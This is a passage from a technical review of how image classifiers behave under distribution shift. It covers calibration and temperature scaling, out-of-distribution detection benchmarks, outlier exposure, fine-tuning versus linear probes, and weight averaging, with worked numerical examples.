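Su and colleagues fitted a temperature on held-out images of the seen subtypes. For ResNet-50 on ImageNet-25, this lowered the ECE on unseen subtypes only from 21.7% to 17.8%. Vector scaling, which adjusts each class separately, lowered it to 16.6% but hardly helped on two smaller datasets. The fitted temperature was too low because the network had been only slightly overconfident on the images used to fit it.

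Confidence also became worse at separating right answers from wrong ones, with the AUROC falling from 0.931 on seen subtypes to 0.783 on unseen ones. Su and colleagues argue that no temperature can repair this, because temperature scaling preserves the order of the confidences. With 25 classes, scaling can change that order, and they do not report the AUROC after scaling. But scaling adds no information, so a right and a wrong answer with identical scores stay tied at every temperature, as Model A's answers would.

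They also report that the area under the risk–coverage curve, which averages the error rate over all levels of coverage, rose 18-fold, from 0.011 to 0.196. This figure overstates the damage to the ranking. For an error rate e, even a perfect ordering gives an area of

e + (1 − e) ln(1 − e)

which is about 0.004 for the 9.0% of errors on seen subtypes and 0.090 for the 39.3% on unseen ones. A perfect ranking would thus have risen about 21-fold. The AUROC is better evidence here because it does not depend directly on the number of errors.

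### Confident mistakes on retina scans

When confidence no longer ranks a network's answers reliably, relying on the most confident ones is risky. Tran and colleagues found that, on the retina scans from India, accuracy on the remaining scans rose and then fell as they withheld more of the least certain ones. In an invented example of how this can happen, a network diagnoses 100 scans and gets 13 wrong.

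| Scans kept, most confident first | Errors among them | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 13 | 87% |
| 60 | 5 | 92% |
| 20 | 4 | 80% |

The first 40 scans withheld contain eight errors, so removing them raises accuracy on the rest. The next 40 contain only one error, so removing them leaves four confident mistakes among the last 20 scans. Accuracy on the remaining scans falls whenever the withheld group is more accurate than the group that stays. If a specialist diagnoses the withheld scans perfectly, withholding the second 40 still reduces the clinic's total errors from five to four, but it requires 40 more referrals. A clinic that automates only the 20 most confident diagnoses, believing they are the safest, gets a higher error rate on them (20%) than it would by automating all 100 (13%).

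The log-likelihood gives a rough idea of how confident the real mistakes were. The single network from the opening of the retina example was right on 86.8% of Indian scans, with an average negative log-likelihood of 1.07 per scan. A correct yes-or-no diagnosis has a probability of at least one half, so its negative log-likelihood is at most 0.69, and the correct diagnoses together contribute at most 0.60 to the average. The remaining 0.47 or more comes from the 13.2% of scans that the network got wrong, which therefore have an average negative log-likelihood of at least 3.5. That means a typical confidence of about 97% in the wrong diagnosis. The true figure was probably higher, since few correct diagnoses would have been close to fifty-fifty.

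### When a separate estimator fails

Since confidence is unreliable under shift, a developer might train a second model to predict when the first one is wrong. *Dynamic Distribution-Aware Uncertainty Tracking in Vision-Language Representation Learning* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested one such estimator, ViLU, with CLIP. ViLU is a small network that uses CLIP's internal features to predict whether CLIP's answer is right. The tested version had learned only from labelled ImageNet photographs.

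| Test images | CLIP's accuracy | AUROC for errors, ViLU | AUROC for errors, CLIP's own confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 66.7% | 0.895 | 0.808 |
| ImageNet-R (art, cartoons and other renditions) | 74.3% | 0.782 | 0.783 |
| ImageNet-C (corrupted photographs) | 46.8% | 0.734 | 0.721 |

CLIP recognised renditions well despite the change of style. Its higher accuracy on them does not show that they are easier than photographs, since ImageNet-R covers only 200 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. However, ViLU's advantage over CLIP's own confidence fell from 0.087 to nothing on renditions and to 0.013 on corrupted photographs. On renditions, ViLU tended to report high uncertainty whether or not CLIP was right, which is the opposite of the overconfidence in the subtype study. An uncertainty estimator trained on one source can therefore become unreliable on shifted data even when the main network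 remains accurate.

Zhou and colleagues propose a replacement that describes each class by a normal distribution of CLIP features and updates these distributions as new, unlabelled images arrive. It assumes the classes form roughly normal clusters and that CLIP's predictions are accurate enough to assign new images to them. Its AUROC was 0.905 on renditions and 0.863 on corrupted photographs. However, ViLU had no access to the new images in the main comparison. When Zhou and colleagues combined ViLU with an existing method that adapts to unlabelled data, its AUROC reached 0.841 and 0.805, so access to the new images could account for about half the difference between the two methods.

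### Recalibration on the new data

The most direct way to correct overconfidence is to use labels from the new source. Su and colleagues used labels from the unseen subtypes to fit a temperature for them. This temperature was about 2 to 3, compared with 1.2 to 1.7 for the seen subtypes, and it lowered the ECE on unseen subtypes to between 2% and 5%. This single parameter corrected most of the average overconfidence, but it could not separate correct predictions from incorrect ones.

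The new temperature made the network underconfident on seen subtypes, where the ECE rose to about 10%. If images of seen and unseen subtypes arrive together, the developer has to know which are which, and the network's confidence separates them poorly, with an AUROC of 0.72 on ImageNet-25. A hospital that knows which camera took each scan does not have this problem. A common alternative is to give more weight to the old labelled images that resemble the new ones, but Su and colleagues point out that this cannot work when almost none do.

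Detecting the problem takes fewer labels than correcting it precisely. With 100 labelled images and a true accuracy of 60%, the estimated accuracy has a standard error of about 5 points, so a 20-point gap between average confidence and accuracy would usually be obvious.

### A prior that depends on the new input

Other methods try to lower confidence without any labels from the new source. Slavutsky and Blei do this with a Bayesian prior over the weights that depends on the input to be classified, x*. For a choice between two classes, let p_i be the probability that a network with weights θ gives to "dog" for training image i, and let p* be its probability for the new image. Their prior is then

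p(θ | x_1, …, x_N, x*) ∝ p*(1 − p*) × Π_i p_i(1 − p_i)

The factor p*(1 − p*) is 0.25 for a fifty-fifty prediction and about 0.02 for a prediction of 98%. Weights that lead to a 98% prediction about the new image therefore start with about a thirteenth of the prior probability they would have if they led to a fifty-fifty prediction. Labels for similar training images easily outweigh this difference. Without such labels, as with the image of unusual brightness, the prediction can stay uncertain.

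The same factor applies to every training image, where it acts like two made-up labels, one for each class. At full strength, it would cap a flexible network's confidence at about two-thirds even on images that are all dogs, since each real "dog" label comes with a made-up "dog" and a made-up "cat". Slavutsky and Blei avoid this by scaling down the prior's contribution to training by a factor of 100 to 1,000, which they choose by search. The network's caution therefore still depends on a setting that the training data alone cannot justify.

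Slavutsky and Blei simulate shifts with small random samples of the training set. They prove that with enough samples, at least one will probably resemble the later test data, as long as the training data cover the same kinds of input, but the number required can be enormous. In their experiment on CIFAR-10, 10% of the training images and 90% of the test images were corrupted. The probability that a random sample of 20 training images contains at least 18 corrupted ones is about 2 × 10⁻¹⁶. They simulated only ten shifts at a time, so the proof cannot explain their good results.

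Those results also cover only part of what the method aims to do. On artificial data with a gap in the middle of the training inputs, the method's calibration error was 0.011, compared with 0.018 for the best of three rivals. The results on real data show better accuracy for images and equal or lower prediction errors for regression, but include no calibration figures. The image classifiers were small convolutional networks trained on at most 5,000 images, so it is unknown whether the method would correct overconfidence in a large network.

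### How much error a prediction can withstand

*Robustness quantification* avoids estimating how uncertain a prediction is. It measures how far the model could be from the truth before its answer changed. Detavernier and De Bock (2026), in *Robustness Quantification and Uncertainty Quantification*, apply it to classifiers that model the joint probability P(c, f) of a class c and a set of features f. Suppose that a share ε of this distribution is wrong and could be anything. In the worst case, all of that share goes to the runner-up class. If Δ is the difference in joint probability between the top class and the runner-up, the answer changes when

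(1 − ε)Δ = ε, so ε = Δ / (1 + Δ)

This value of ε is the robustness score. Unlike softmax confidence, it depends on how unusual an input is. Two inputs may both have a 95% to 5% split between classes, but if one is a thousand times less likely under the model, its Δ is a thousand times smaller.

Detavernier and De Bock compared this simple version, and a local version that lets each of the model's parameters be wrong separately, with six uncertainty measures. They used accuracy–rejection curves on 14 small tabular datasets. The simple version ranked predictions poorly in most of the tests, and the local version did better. With naive Bayes, a simple classifier that treats features as independent within each class, the local score ranked predictions best on 6 of the 14 datasets. With only 50 training examples, and a fifth of their feature values replaced at random, it was best on 9. Their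 2025 study on artificial data similarly found that robustness scores were competitive when data had shifted or were scarce. But the local score did clearly worse on some datasets, including one about heart scans, where its average accuracy over all rejection rates was 91.3%, compared with 95.5% for the best uncertainty measure.

Detavernier and De Bock also combined the two approaches by averaging their rankings. For naive Bayes with ordinary training data, combining an uncertainty measure with the simple robustness score worked better than either alone on 8 of the 14 datasets, although the robustness score did badly by itself. These methods only rank predictions, so they complement recalibration, which corrects the average confidence but not the order. Neither robustness score is yet available for neural networks. An ordinary image classifier models p(y|x) but not the joint distribution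 P(c, f), and the local score would require searching millions of weights for the smallest change that alters an answer.

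## Should a network classify an unfamiliar input or reject it?

Robust generalisation and open-set recognition can conflict when an input is new. A network trained on photographs of dogs should classify a drawing of a dog as a dog, but it should reject a coyote. Both are unfamiliar, and in many ways the drawing looks less like the training photographs than the coyote does. Suppose an unfamiliarity score is 0.1 for an ordinary dog photograph, 0.5 for the coyote and 0.8 for the drawing. If the network rejects every input that scores above a threshold, no threshold will make it reject the coyote and accept the drawing.

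A better score would rise when the object changes but not when only the style does. But the training photographs contain no drawings or coyotes, so they give the network no direct evidence about which differences matter.

### Training a network to be unsure

One way to improve rejection is *outlier exposure*, which Hendrycks and colleagues introduced in 2018. A developer collects auxiliary images that belong to none of the network's K classes, and trains the network to spread its probability evenly over the classes for each of them:

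loss = average of −log p(y|x) over labelled images + α × average of −(1/K) Σ_k log p(k|x′) over auxiliary images

The number α sets the weight of the auxiliary images. With ten classes, the second average is lowest, at 2.30, when the network gives every class a probability of 10%. The average rises to 5.50 if the network gives one class 98% and splits the rest evenly.

This training can also affect images that the network should classify. Suppose that images like x are r times as common among the auxiliary images as among the labelled ones, and that a share q_k of the labelled ones belong to class k. A network that minimised the loss perfectly would predict

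p(k|x) = (q_k + αr/K) / (1 + αr)

If there are ten classes, α = 0.5, and all the labelled images similar to x show dogs, the network gives "dog" a probability of 70% when r is 1. When r is 100, it gives "dog" 11.8% and every other class 9.8%. The answer is still right, but a small error in training could change it. Drawings of dogs are at risk of this because they are rare among labelled photographs and may share features with the auxiliary images.

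Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) measured both effects in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with and without outlier exposure (auxiliary images from TIN-597, α = 0.5), three times each. They then tested how well the networks detected new classes on CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet, handwritten digits, house numbers, textures and scenes. Outlier exposure improved detection on most of these sets but not on the handwritten digits, probably because the digits look so unlike natural images.

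To test covariate shift, they used CIFAR-10 images with 15 kinds of corruption, and images of the same classes from two other collections, CINIC-10 and STL-10. Outlier exposure lowered accuracy by more than 10% across these sets, and also lowered it significantly on ordinary CIFAR-10 images. Since accuracy on shifted data usually follows clean accuracy, some of the loss may come from a generally worse classifier rather than a specific conflict between rejecting and generalising.

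### What detectors measure

Li and colleagues argue that outlier exposure does not fix the underlying problem. Softmax confidence and similar scores measure uncertainty about which known class an input belongs to, while feature distances measure how unusual the network's representation of the input is. Neither measures whether the input comes from a different distribution, and training only on known classes does not require a network to learn the features that would reveal this.

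Distinguishing aeroplanes, cats and trucks doesn't require learning what separates cats from dogs, so a ResNet-18 trained on that task represented dogs almost exactly like cats. The Mahalanobis distance detected dogs with an AUROC of only 0.537. The opposite error also occurs, because a network can have low confidence on an ordinary ImageNet photograph that shows several objects. The AUROC for separating such photographs from images of new classes was only about 0.6.

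Some common remedies can also fail to flag unfamiliar inputs. Disagreement within an ensemble reflects how much the training data leave undecided, so it shrinks as the data grow, even though an animal missing from the data, such as a coyote, remains just as unfamiliar. A developer could instead add an "anything else" class, but this requires examples that resemble the unknown inputs the network will receive. Li and colleagues trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as the extra class. It recognised bottles and cans as unknown but did badly on hamsters and mice, which resemble porcupines more than they resemble cups or skyscrapers.

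Modelling the distribution of known inputs, p(x), does not solve the problem either. In one example, known and unknown inputs follow normal distributions with variance 1 and means of 0 and 2, respectively. The correct model of the known inputs ranks inputs by distance from 0, which gives an AUROC of about 0.86. Ranking by x itself would give 0.92, because unknown inputs tend to be larger. The best ranking depends on where the unknown inputs lie, which the known data do not show.

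The paper shows that no detector built this way can come with a guarantee, but its claim about "irreducible" error is too strong. Li and colleagues estimated the best possible detection by training a linear classifier on the features of both known and unknown images. Even with the largest DINOv2 network, its AUROC was below 0.95 on a hard ImageNet test, but a non-linear classifier or features from another layer might do better. Detectors can also be useful without a guarantee, as the near-perfect scores on easy pairs of datasets show.

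### Changed appearance and new classes

Most tests of open-set recognition could not show whether a detector was responding to a new object or only to a new kind of picture. Yang, Zhou and Liu (2022), in *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection*, therefore added shifted images of known classes to the inputs that a detector should accept. Their benchmarks also include ordinary test images, images of new classes that resemble the known ones, and images of new classes that differ greatly from them.

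In one benchmark, a network trained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, should accept digits from envelopes and house numbers but reject images of letters. When the known inputs were only 10,000 MNIST digits, softmax confidence detected letters with an AUROC of 0.888. When 35,330 of the shifted digits were added, the AUROC fell to 0.325, much worse than chance. This combined AUROC is the average of the AUROCs for the two groups of digits, weighted by group size. If both figures come from the same network, the AUROC for letters against shifted digits alone was about 0.17, which means the network was usually more confident about a letter than about a digit in an unfamiliar style.

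Yang, Zhou and Liu also built a score from simple statistics of the network's first layer, which mostly reflect style. On the older test, which had no shifted digits, this score detected letters with an AUROC of 0.998, better than confidence did. A detector could therefore do almost perfectly on that test without using the image's content.

Their proposed detector, SEM, tries to subtract the style:

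SEM(x) = log p(x) − log p(style of x)

Here x stands for the network's final features, and the formula assumes that style and content vary independently. SEM detected letters with an AUROC of 0.967 despite the shifted digits. On similar new classes in a CIFAR-10 benchmark, its advantage over confidence was much smaller (0.757 against 0.716). On a chest X-ray benchmark, it detected CT scans almost perfectly but scored only 0.525 on CIFAR-10 pictures, which look nothing like X-rays. Subtracting the style can therefore remove evidence that would help detect unfamiliar inputs.

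In *OpenOOD v1.5*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) extended full-spectrum tests to ImageNet and compared nearly 40 methods. They report that the task was a significant challenge for all current approaches and that no method was best on every dataset. Data augmentation improved detection whether or not the tests included shifted images of known classes, so training that makes networks more robust need not make them worse at rejection.

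The reverse approach is to keep the appearance constant and change only the class. For *ImageNet-OOD*, Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023) took their unknown images from ImageNet-21K, because it was collected in the same way as the standard 1,000-class ImageNet. They removed broader and narrower versions of the known classes, such as "frozen dessert" for a network trained to recognize "ice cream". They also removed classes that people cannot reliably tell from known ones, such as violas and violins, and all organisms, because the labels for living things overlap inconsistently. After about 26 hours of manual selection and review, 31,807 images in 637 classes remained.

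This selection also raises doubts about older results. For example, the benchmark of Galil and colleagues treats "basin" as an unfamiliar class, but many of its images look just like those of the known class "lakeside". Some of the near-chance scores on the benchmark's hardest groups may therefore occur because images of known scenes were labeled as unfamiliar.

Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky tested nine detectors on 13 convolutional networks. The table gives the AUROC for separating images of their new classes from four kinds of images of known classes.

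| Detector | Ordinary photographs | Corrupted photographs | Renditions | Sketches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 0.798 | 0.555 | 0.480 | 0.464 |
| Largest raw class score | 0.805 | 0.523 | 0.404 | 0.410 |
| ViM, which combines features and class scores | 0.798 | 0.464 | 0.359 | 0.318 |
| Distance to nearest training features | 0.593 | 0.397 | 0.369 | 0.263 |

All nine detectors scored below 0.5 on renditions and sketches, so they tended to rate a sketch of a known object as stranger than a photograph of an unknown one. Softmax confidence performed best. The newer detectors' gains on earlier tests also mostly disappeared on the new dataset. The best detector on OpenImage-O, whose images come from a different source than ImageNet's, beat softmax confidence by 5.5 points there but was 0.3 points worse on the new dataset, where no detector beat confidence by more than a point.

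Even on networks with random weights, which have learned no classes, the detectors rated blurred photographs as unknown, and noisy photographs and renditions as known. They performed close to chance on the ImageNet-OOD images, which suggests that these images differ little from ordinary ImageNet photographs in simple visual statistics.

### Learning from unlabelled deployment data

If the training data cannot show which changes matter, a developer could use images from the place where the network will work. Bai, Canal and colleagues (2023), in *Feed Two Birds with One Scone*, assume that a developer can collect such images but has no labels for them. The collection mixes ordinary images, shifted images of known classes and images of new classes:

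P_wild = (1 − π_c − π_s) P_in + π_c P_covariate + π_s P_semantic

An earlier method, WOODS, learns to reject as many of these unlabelled images as possible while still accepting and correctly classifying the labelled training images. This works if the only unusual images are of new classes. If the collection also contains noisy photographs of dogs, the training objective rewards the network for rejecting them too. WOODS rejects them by lowering their class scores, which makes the scores more equal and causes classification errors. Bai and colleagues explain the trade-off this way.

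Their own method, SCONE, works with the *energy* of an input, computed from the class scores z_k:

E(x) = −log Σ_k exp(z_k)

Energy is low when at least one class score is high, and the network rejects inputs with energy above zero. WOODS only requires labelled images to have energy below zero, so its boundary can lie right next to them. SCONE requires most of them to have energy below a negative number η, such as −10. This pushes the boundary away from the labelled images, so shifted images with similar features can also fall below zero and be classified.

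Bai and colleagues tested these methods on CIFAR-10. Half of the unlabelled images were noisy CIFAR-10 images, a tenth were house numbers, and the rest were ordinary. FPR95 is the share of unknown images that a detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of ordinary ones, so lower is better.

| Method | Accuracy, ordinary images | Accuracy, noisy images | FPR95, house numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
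| Ordinary training, with an energy score | 94.8% | 75.1% | 35.6% |
| Outlier exposure on the unlabelled images | 94.7% | 37.6% | 0.8% |
| WOODS | 94.9% | 52.8% | 2.1% |
| SCONE | 94.7% | 84.7% | 10.9% |

Outlier exposure halved the accuracy on noisy images while leaving ordinary accuracy almost unchanged. The cause seems to be the noisy images in the unlabelled collection, from which the network learned to reject noisy pictures of dogs as well as house numbers. When Bai and colleagues left out the noisy images and kept the house numbers, WOODS reached 76.4% accuracy on noisy images and an FPR95 of 1.2%, better than ordinary training on both measures.

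SCONE reduces the conflict but does not remove it. Its accuracy on noisy images was 32 points higher than WOODS's, but it accepted about five times as many house numbers. Setting η to −50 raised FPR95 to 19.2% without improving accuracy. On a 100-class version of ImageNet, SCONE raised accuracy on noisy images from 44.5% to 65.3% but also raised FPR95 from 10.5% to 27.1%.

Bai and colleagues also prove a result for two classes. It assumes that the features of every shifted image lie within a distance δ of those of a training image of the same class. The network computes one number f from the features and uses f/2 and −f/2 as its class scores, so the sign of f decides the class. Moving a distance δ changes f by at most Lδ. If every training image is classified correctly with energy below η, then |f| > −2η − 2 log 2 for each of them. The condition

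η < −log 2 − Lδ/2

makes this larger than Lδ, so f cannot change sign between a training image and its shifted counterpart. The network therefore classifies every shifted image correctly.

The proof does not cover rejection, however. With class scores of f/2 and −f/2, the energy is −log(e^(f/2) + e^(−f/2)), which is at most −log 2 and therefore always below zero, so this simplified network accepts every input, including every coyote. The proof also implies that the network would classify any unknown animal as a dog if the animal's features lie within δ of a training dog's. A network can satisfy both requirements only if, in its feature space, drawings of dogs are closer to photographs of dogs than coyotes are.

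SCONE also needs data that many developers lack. In the experiments, the unlabelled images had the same type of noise as the later test images, and the unknown images in both sets came from the same source. Zhang and colleagues forbid any overlap between auxiliary and test classes in their benchmark, because overlap turns detection into ordinary classification. Bai and colleagues' setup is realistic for a clinic that keeps seeing the same unfamiliar condition, but it provides little evidence of how the network would handle a condition that appears for the first time.

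### Which inputs should a network reject?

Researchers also disagree about what the network should do. Zhang and colleagues, like Yang, Zhou and Liu, base the decision on whether the input belongs to a known class, so the network should accept and classify a blurry image of a dog. The formal definition in *OpenOOD v1.5* does not quite fit this view. Under that definition, a distribution is out-of-distribution if nearly all of its examples lie where the reference distribution has almost none. Drawings of dogs meet this condition when the reference consists only of photographs, although Zhang and colleagues would count them as known.

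Others define the inputs to reject as those the network cannot handle. In *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*, Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained networks to classify skin lesions as malignant or benign, using images without ink marks or colour charts. They then treated images with these features as inputs to detect and reject, although ink does not change the diagnosis. Accuracy was about 20 points lower on images with purple ink and 9 points lower on those with black ink. Hospitals do not record which images contain ink, so the only way to find them is to check the images.

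Anthony and colleagues found that most of 40 detection methods did worse when the ink or chart had a different colour from the lesion. Feature-based methods lost 7.1 AUROC points on average, and confidence-based methods lost 1.5. To check that colour was the cause, they recoloured the charts digitally and found the same pattern. They also added small squares to chest X-rays. Bright squares were easier to detect than dark ones, but darkening the hearts in the training images reversed this. The size of the effect depends on the settings, and for some layers of the network the Mahalanobis distance showed the opposite pattern with ink.

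A third approach, *failure detection*, rejects an input if the network would misclassify it. The network should then accept a drawing that it classifies correctly, but always reject a coyote if it has no class for coyotes. By this standard, softmax confidence beat the other eight detectors in every comparison that Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky made. The largest raw class score had seemed slightly better at finding new classes, but only because it ranked more misclassified photographs of known classes as familiar, which is a fault in a clinic.

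Failure detection seems the better goal when the purpose is to avoid errors, because it makes the decision depend on costs and not on the type of shift. If a specialist would always give the right diagnosis, a clinic should refer an image when

probability of error × cost of an error > cost of a referral

Suppose the network is right on 95% of ordinary images, which would make it right on 75% of images with purple ink and 86% of images with black ink. If a wrong diagnosis costs ten times as much as a referral, the clinic should refer any image with more than a 10% chance of error, including those with either colour of ink. If it costs five times as much, the threshold is 20%, and only images with purple ink need a referral. A more robust network might need no referrals for ink at all. Detecting new classes would still matter for other purposes, such as deciding which classes to add to the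 network.

The probability of error is hard to estimate because a network's confidence often stays too high after a shift. Unfamiliarity scores are not a good substitute. Anthony and colleagues found only a weak correlation (0.39) across ink colours between how much accuracy fell and how well the Mahalanobis distance detected the ink.

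## What does adapting a network do to its robustness and confidence?

Fine-tuning can make a network more accurate on data like its training examples but less accurate on data from elsewhere. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) compares two ways of training one version of CLIP on ImageNet photographs. A linear probe, which left CLIP's features unchanged, correctly classified 79.7% of new ImageNet photographs and 70.6% of the artistic renditions in ImageNet-R. Full fine-tuning, which adjusted every weight, reached 81.7% on the photographs but 52.4% on the renditions.

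Both networks started from the same features and learned from the same labels. CLIP's features were therefore good enough to recognise many renditions that the fine-tuned network got wrong.

### How fine-tuning distorts features

A new output layer for fine-tuning usually starts with random or zero weights, so it produces bad class scores even from good features. The first errors are therefore large, and gradient descent reduces them by changing the output layer and the pretrained features at the same time.

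Kumar and colleagues analyse what happens next in a network with two linear layers. A matrix B turns an input x into features Bx, and output weights v turn the features into a prediction vᵀBx. If X holds the training inputs, one per row, and Y the right answers, the squared error is L = ‖XBᵀv − Y‖². Its gradient with respect to B is

∇_B L = 2v(XBᵀv − Y)ᵀX

Let u be a direction in the input space that never occurs in the training data X, so that Xu = 0. The gradient then has no effect on Bu, so the features for that direction keep their pretrained values while training changes the features for directions that do occur in the data. Kumar and colleagues call this *feature distortion*.

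An example with two inputs shows the harm. Suppose x₁ measures the evidence for a dog in a photograph and x₂ the evidence for a dog in a drawing. The right output is 2(x₁ + x₂), and the network computes v(b₁x₁ + b₂x₂). Pretraining has set b₁ and b₂ to 1, which is ideal, and v starts at 0. All the images used to adapt the network are photographs, so x₂ is always zero.

A linear probe changes only v and learns v = 2, which is right for both photographs and drawings. Fine-tuning changes v and b₁ together. If the steps are very small, v² − b₁² keeps its initial value of −1, and training ends when vb₁ = 2, at about v = 1.25 and b₁ = 1.60. Photographs get the right output. But b₂ is still 1, so a drawing with x₂ = 1 gets an output of 1.25 instead of 2.

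Stopping early would not help, because v rises from 0 to 1.25 during training and the output for the drawing is closest to 2 at the end. Kumar and colleagues prove a general version of this for linear networks. If the pretrained features are good enough and the shifted data contain directions missing from training, the fine-tuned network's error on the shifted data stays above a positive bound throughout training. They also tried early stopping on real networks, choosing when to stop by accuracy on the shifted test images, which a developer could not normally do. Fine-tuning averaged 61.3% accuracy on those images, compared with 67.1% for linear probes.

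### Fitting the output layer first

The analysis suggests a remedy, which is to train a linear probe, use its weights as the output layer, and only then fine-tune the whole network. In the example with two inputs, fine-tuning would start at v = 2 with no training error, so b₁ would stay at 1 and the network would still give the right output for drawings.

Kumar and colleagues tested this on six training datasets and ten shifted test sets. In one test, a network learned the class "bear" from black bears and sloth bears and then had to recognise brown bears and polar bears. In another, a network learned to classify satellite images from North America and was tested on images from Africa and Europe.

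| Method | Average accuracy, in-distribution | Average accuracy under shift |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 85.1% | 59.3% |
| Linear probe | 82.9% | 66.2% |
| Linear probe, then full fine-tuning | 85.7% | 68.9% |

The combined method did best on average on both kinds of data and took about as much computation as ordinary fine-tuning. But on the North American satellite images it reached 51.8%, compared with 56.5% for ordinary fine-tuning.

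Linear probes beat ordinary fine-tuning on eight of the ten shifted sets. The exceptions were the two mildest shifts, ImageNetV2 and a similar reproduction of CIFAR-10. One dataset raises the probes' average lead from 5.0 points to 6.9. Networks trained on its sketches and tested on its photographs, clip art and paintings scored 24 points lower with fine-tuning than with a probe. Fine-tuning also did worse on new sketches, so it did not simply trade accuracy on shifted data for accuracy on familiar data there.

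The effect of fine-tuning also depends on the quality of the pretrained features, because changing poor features can improve them. When Kumar and colleagues started from an older network with worse features, fine-tuning beat the probe on unfamiliar kinds of animal as well, by 71% to 66%.

The direct evidence for distortion is weaker than the accuracy results. On the animal images, fine-tuning moved the features of in-distribution images by an average distance of 0.0188 and those of shifted images by 0.0167, only 11% less. The theory does predict a smaller change for shifted images, but a network with many layers uses the same weights for every image, so training on black bears also changes the features of polar bears. Fitting the output layer first reduced both distances to about 0.001, which agrees better with the theory.

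A shortage of labels does not explain these results, since the training sets had between 20,000 and over a million images. With very few labels, probes can outperform fine-tuning even on familiar data. Kumar and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Simon Kornblith and colleagues in which fine-tuning was better on all 11 datasets once there were more than 30 examples per class. In a k-shot test with fewer examples, a fine-tuned network may do worse than a probe on both familiar and unfamiliar data.

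### Averaging the weights before and after

CLIP allows another remedy because it can classify images before any fine-tuning. It therefore has a complete set of weights θ₀ for the task. Fine-tuning produces a second set, θ₁. Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021), in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, combine the two by averaging each weight with its counterpart:

θ = (1 − α)θ₀ + αθ₁

The result is a single network, so it takes no longer to classify an image. For the largest CLIP model in the main comparison, with α = 0.5, the accuracies were as follows:

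| Network | ImageNet | Average of five shifted sets | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP before fine-tuning | 76.6% | 73.4% | 77.7% |
| Only the output layer trained | 85.2% | 72.6% | 76.1% |
| All weights fine-tuned | 86.2% | 68.6% | 65.4% |
| Average of the first and third networks | 86.8% | 76.9% | 79.9% |

The averaged network was more accurate than either network it came from, both on ImageNet and under distribution shift. The choice of α hardly mattered, since picking the best value for each column after seeing the test results would have added only 0.3 points on ImageNet and 0.5 on the shifted sets.

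It is surprising that averaging CLIP's original and fine-tuned weights works. If two networks start from different random weights, averaging their weights usually produces a network that does no better than guessing, partly because a unit that detects fur in one network may detect wheels in the other. Fine-tuning starts from CLIP's own weights and seems to stay close enough to them for the units to keep matching roles. Wortsman and colleagues found high accuracy all along the straight line between the two sets of weights, but they say the reason is still an open problem.

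If a developer trains only the output layer, averaging the weights is the same as averaging the class scores, which makes the method easier to understand. Suppose the original CLIP scores a drawing 4 points higher for "dog" than for "cat", while the fine-tuned classifier scores it 2 points higher for "cat". The average is then 1 point higher for "dog", because the network with the larger gap determines the result. Wortsman and colleagues found that the original CLIP more often had the larger gap on most of the shifted sets, while the fine-tuned classifier more often had it on ImageNet.

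Averaging also protects against a poor choice of learning rate that validation on ImageNet would not detect. Two learning rates gave ImageNet accuracies within 0.3 points of each other, but accuracies under shift that differed by up to 8 points. Averaging removed the trade-off even at a learning rate that had made fine-tuning fragile.

On six further tests, including satellite images, wildlife cameras and video frames, averaging raised accuracy under shift by 1.7 to 23.2 points compared with fine-tuning, and lowered accuracy on familiar data by at most 0.3 points. It helped even where the original CLIP was less than 30% accurate. For networks that cannot classify anything before training, *Benchmarking Low-Shot Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (2023) combines the two remedies by averaging a linear probe with the network fine-tuned from it.

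*Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) applies the idea to language models to keep their attempts at maths problems varied. It averages the weights from early and late stages of fine-tuning on such problems, with models such as the small Gemma-2-2B. Late in fine-tuning, a model is more often right on its first attempt, but its attempts become more alike. The averaged model kept the first-attempt accuracy and had a better chance of solving a problem at least once in several attempts. Reinforcement learning also got better results from less data when it started from the averaged weights. This shows that averaging can preserve abilities that fine-tuning erodes in newer models, but variety in attempts at maths problems is not the same as robustness to distribution shift.

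### Better probabilities with a higher calibration error

Adaptation changes more than accuracy. In the texture results of Zhou and colleagues, it greatly improved the model's negative log-likelihood (from 2.70 to 1.93) but slightly raised its ECE (from 0.19 to 0.20).

A hypothetical model with similar scores shows how this can happen. It gives every answer the same confidence, and when it is wrong, it gives the correct texture a small fixed probability.

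| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 46% | 58% |
| Confidence | 65% | 78% |
| Probability of the right texture when the answer is wrong | 1.0% | 1.4% |
| ECE | 0.19 | 0.20 |
| Negative log-likelihood | 2.68 | 1.94 |

Confidence rose by 13 points and accuracy by 12, so the gap between them grew by one point. ECE measures only this gap, while the log-likelihood improves with the 12 extra right answers in every 100. Before adaptation, the negative log-likelihood averages 4.6 for a wrong answer and 0.4 for a right one, so correcting those 12 answers lowers the overall average by 0.50, two-thirds of the total improvement. Most of the rest comes from the model giving the right texture a slightly higher probability when it is still wrong, which ECE doesn't measure either.

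The adapted model is the better choice for finding the likeliest texture or ranking all 47. But adaptation has not helped those who rely on the model's stated confidence without a temperature fitted to textures, which Zhou and colleagues did not try.

### Linear probes and fine-tuning in self-supervised networks

Hesse and colleagues compared calibration after adaptation more broadly. They took *self-supervised* networks, which learn features from images without labels, and adapted them to ImageNet with either a linear probe or full fine-tuning. They compared each group with networks of corresponding designs that had been trained with labels throughout, using the same measures as in their comparison of 326 classifiers.

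| Measure | Supervised → linear probe (13 models) | Supervised → full fine-tuning (25 models) |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.81 → 0.75 (p < 0.2) | 0.81 → 0.84 (p < 0.05) |
| Calibration error | 0.0047 → 0.0029 (p < 0.1) | 0.0034 → 0.0045 (not significant) |
| Out-of-domain robustness | 0.58 → 0.59 (not significant) | 0.58 → 0.73 (p < 0.05) |
| Adversarial robustness | 0.20 → 0.10 (p < 0.05) | 0.16 → 0.24 (p < 0.05) |
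| Corruption robustness | 0.66 → 0.61 (not significant) | 0.67 → 0.73 (not significant) |

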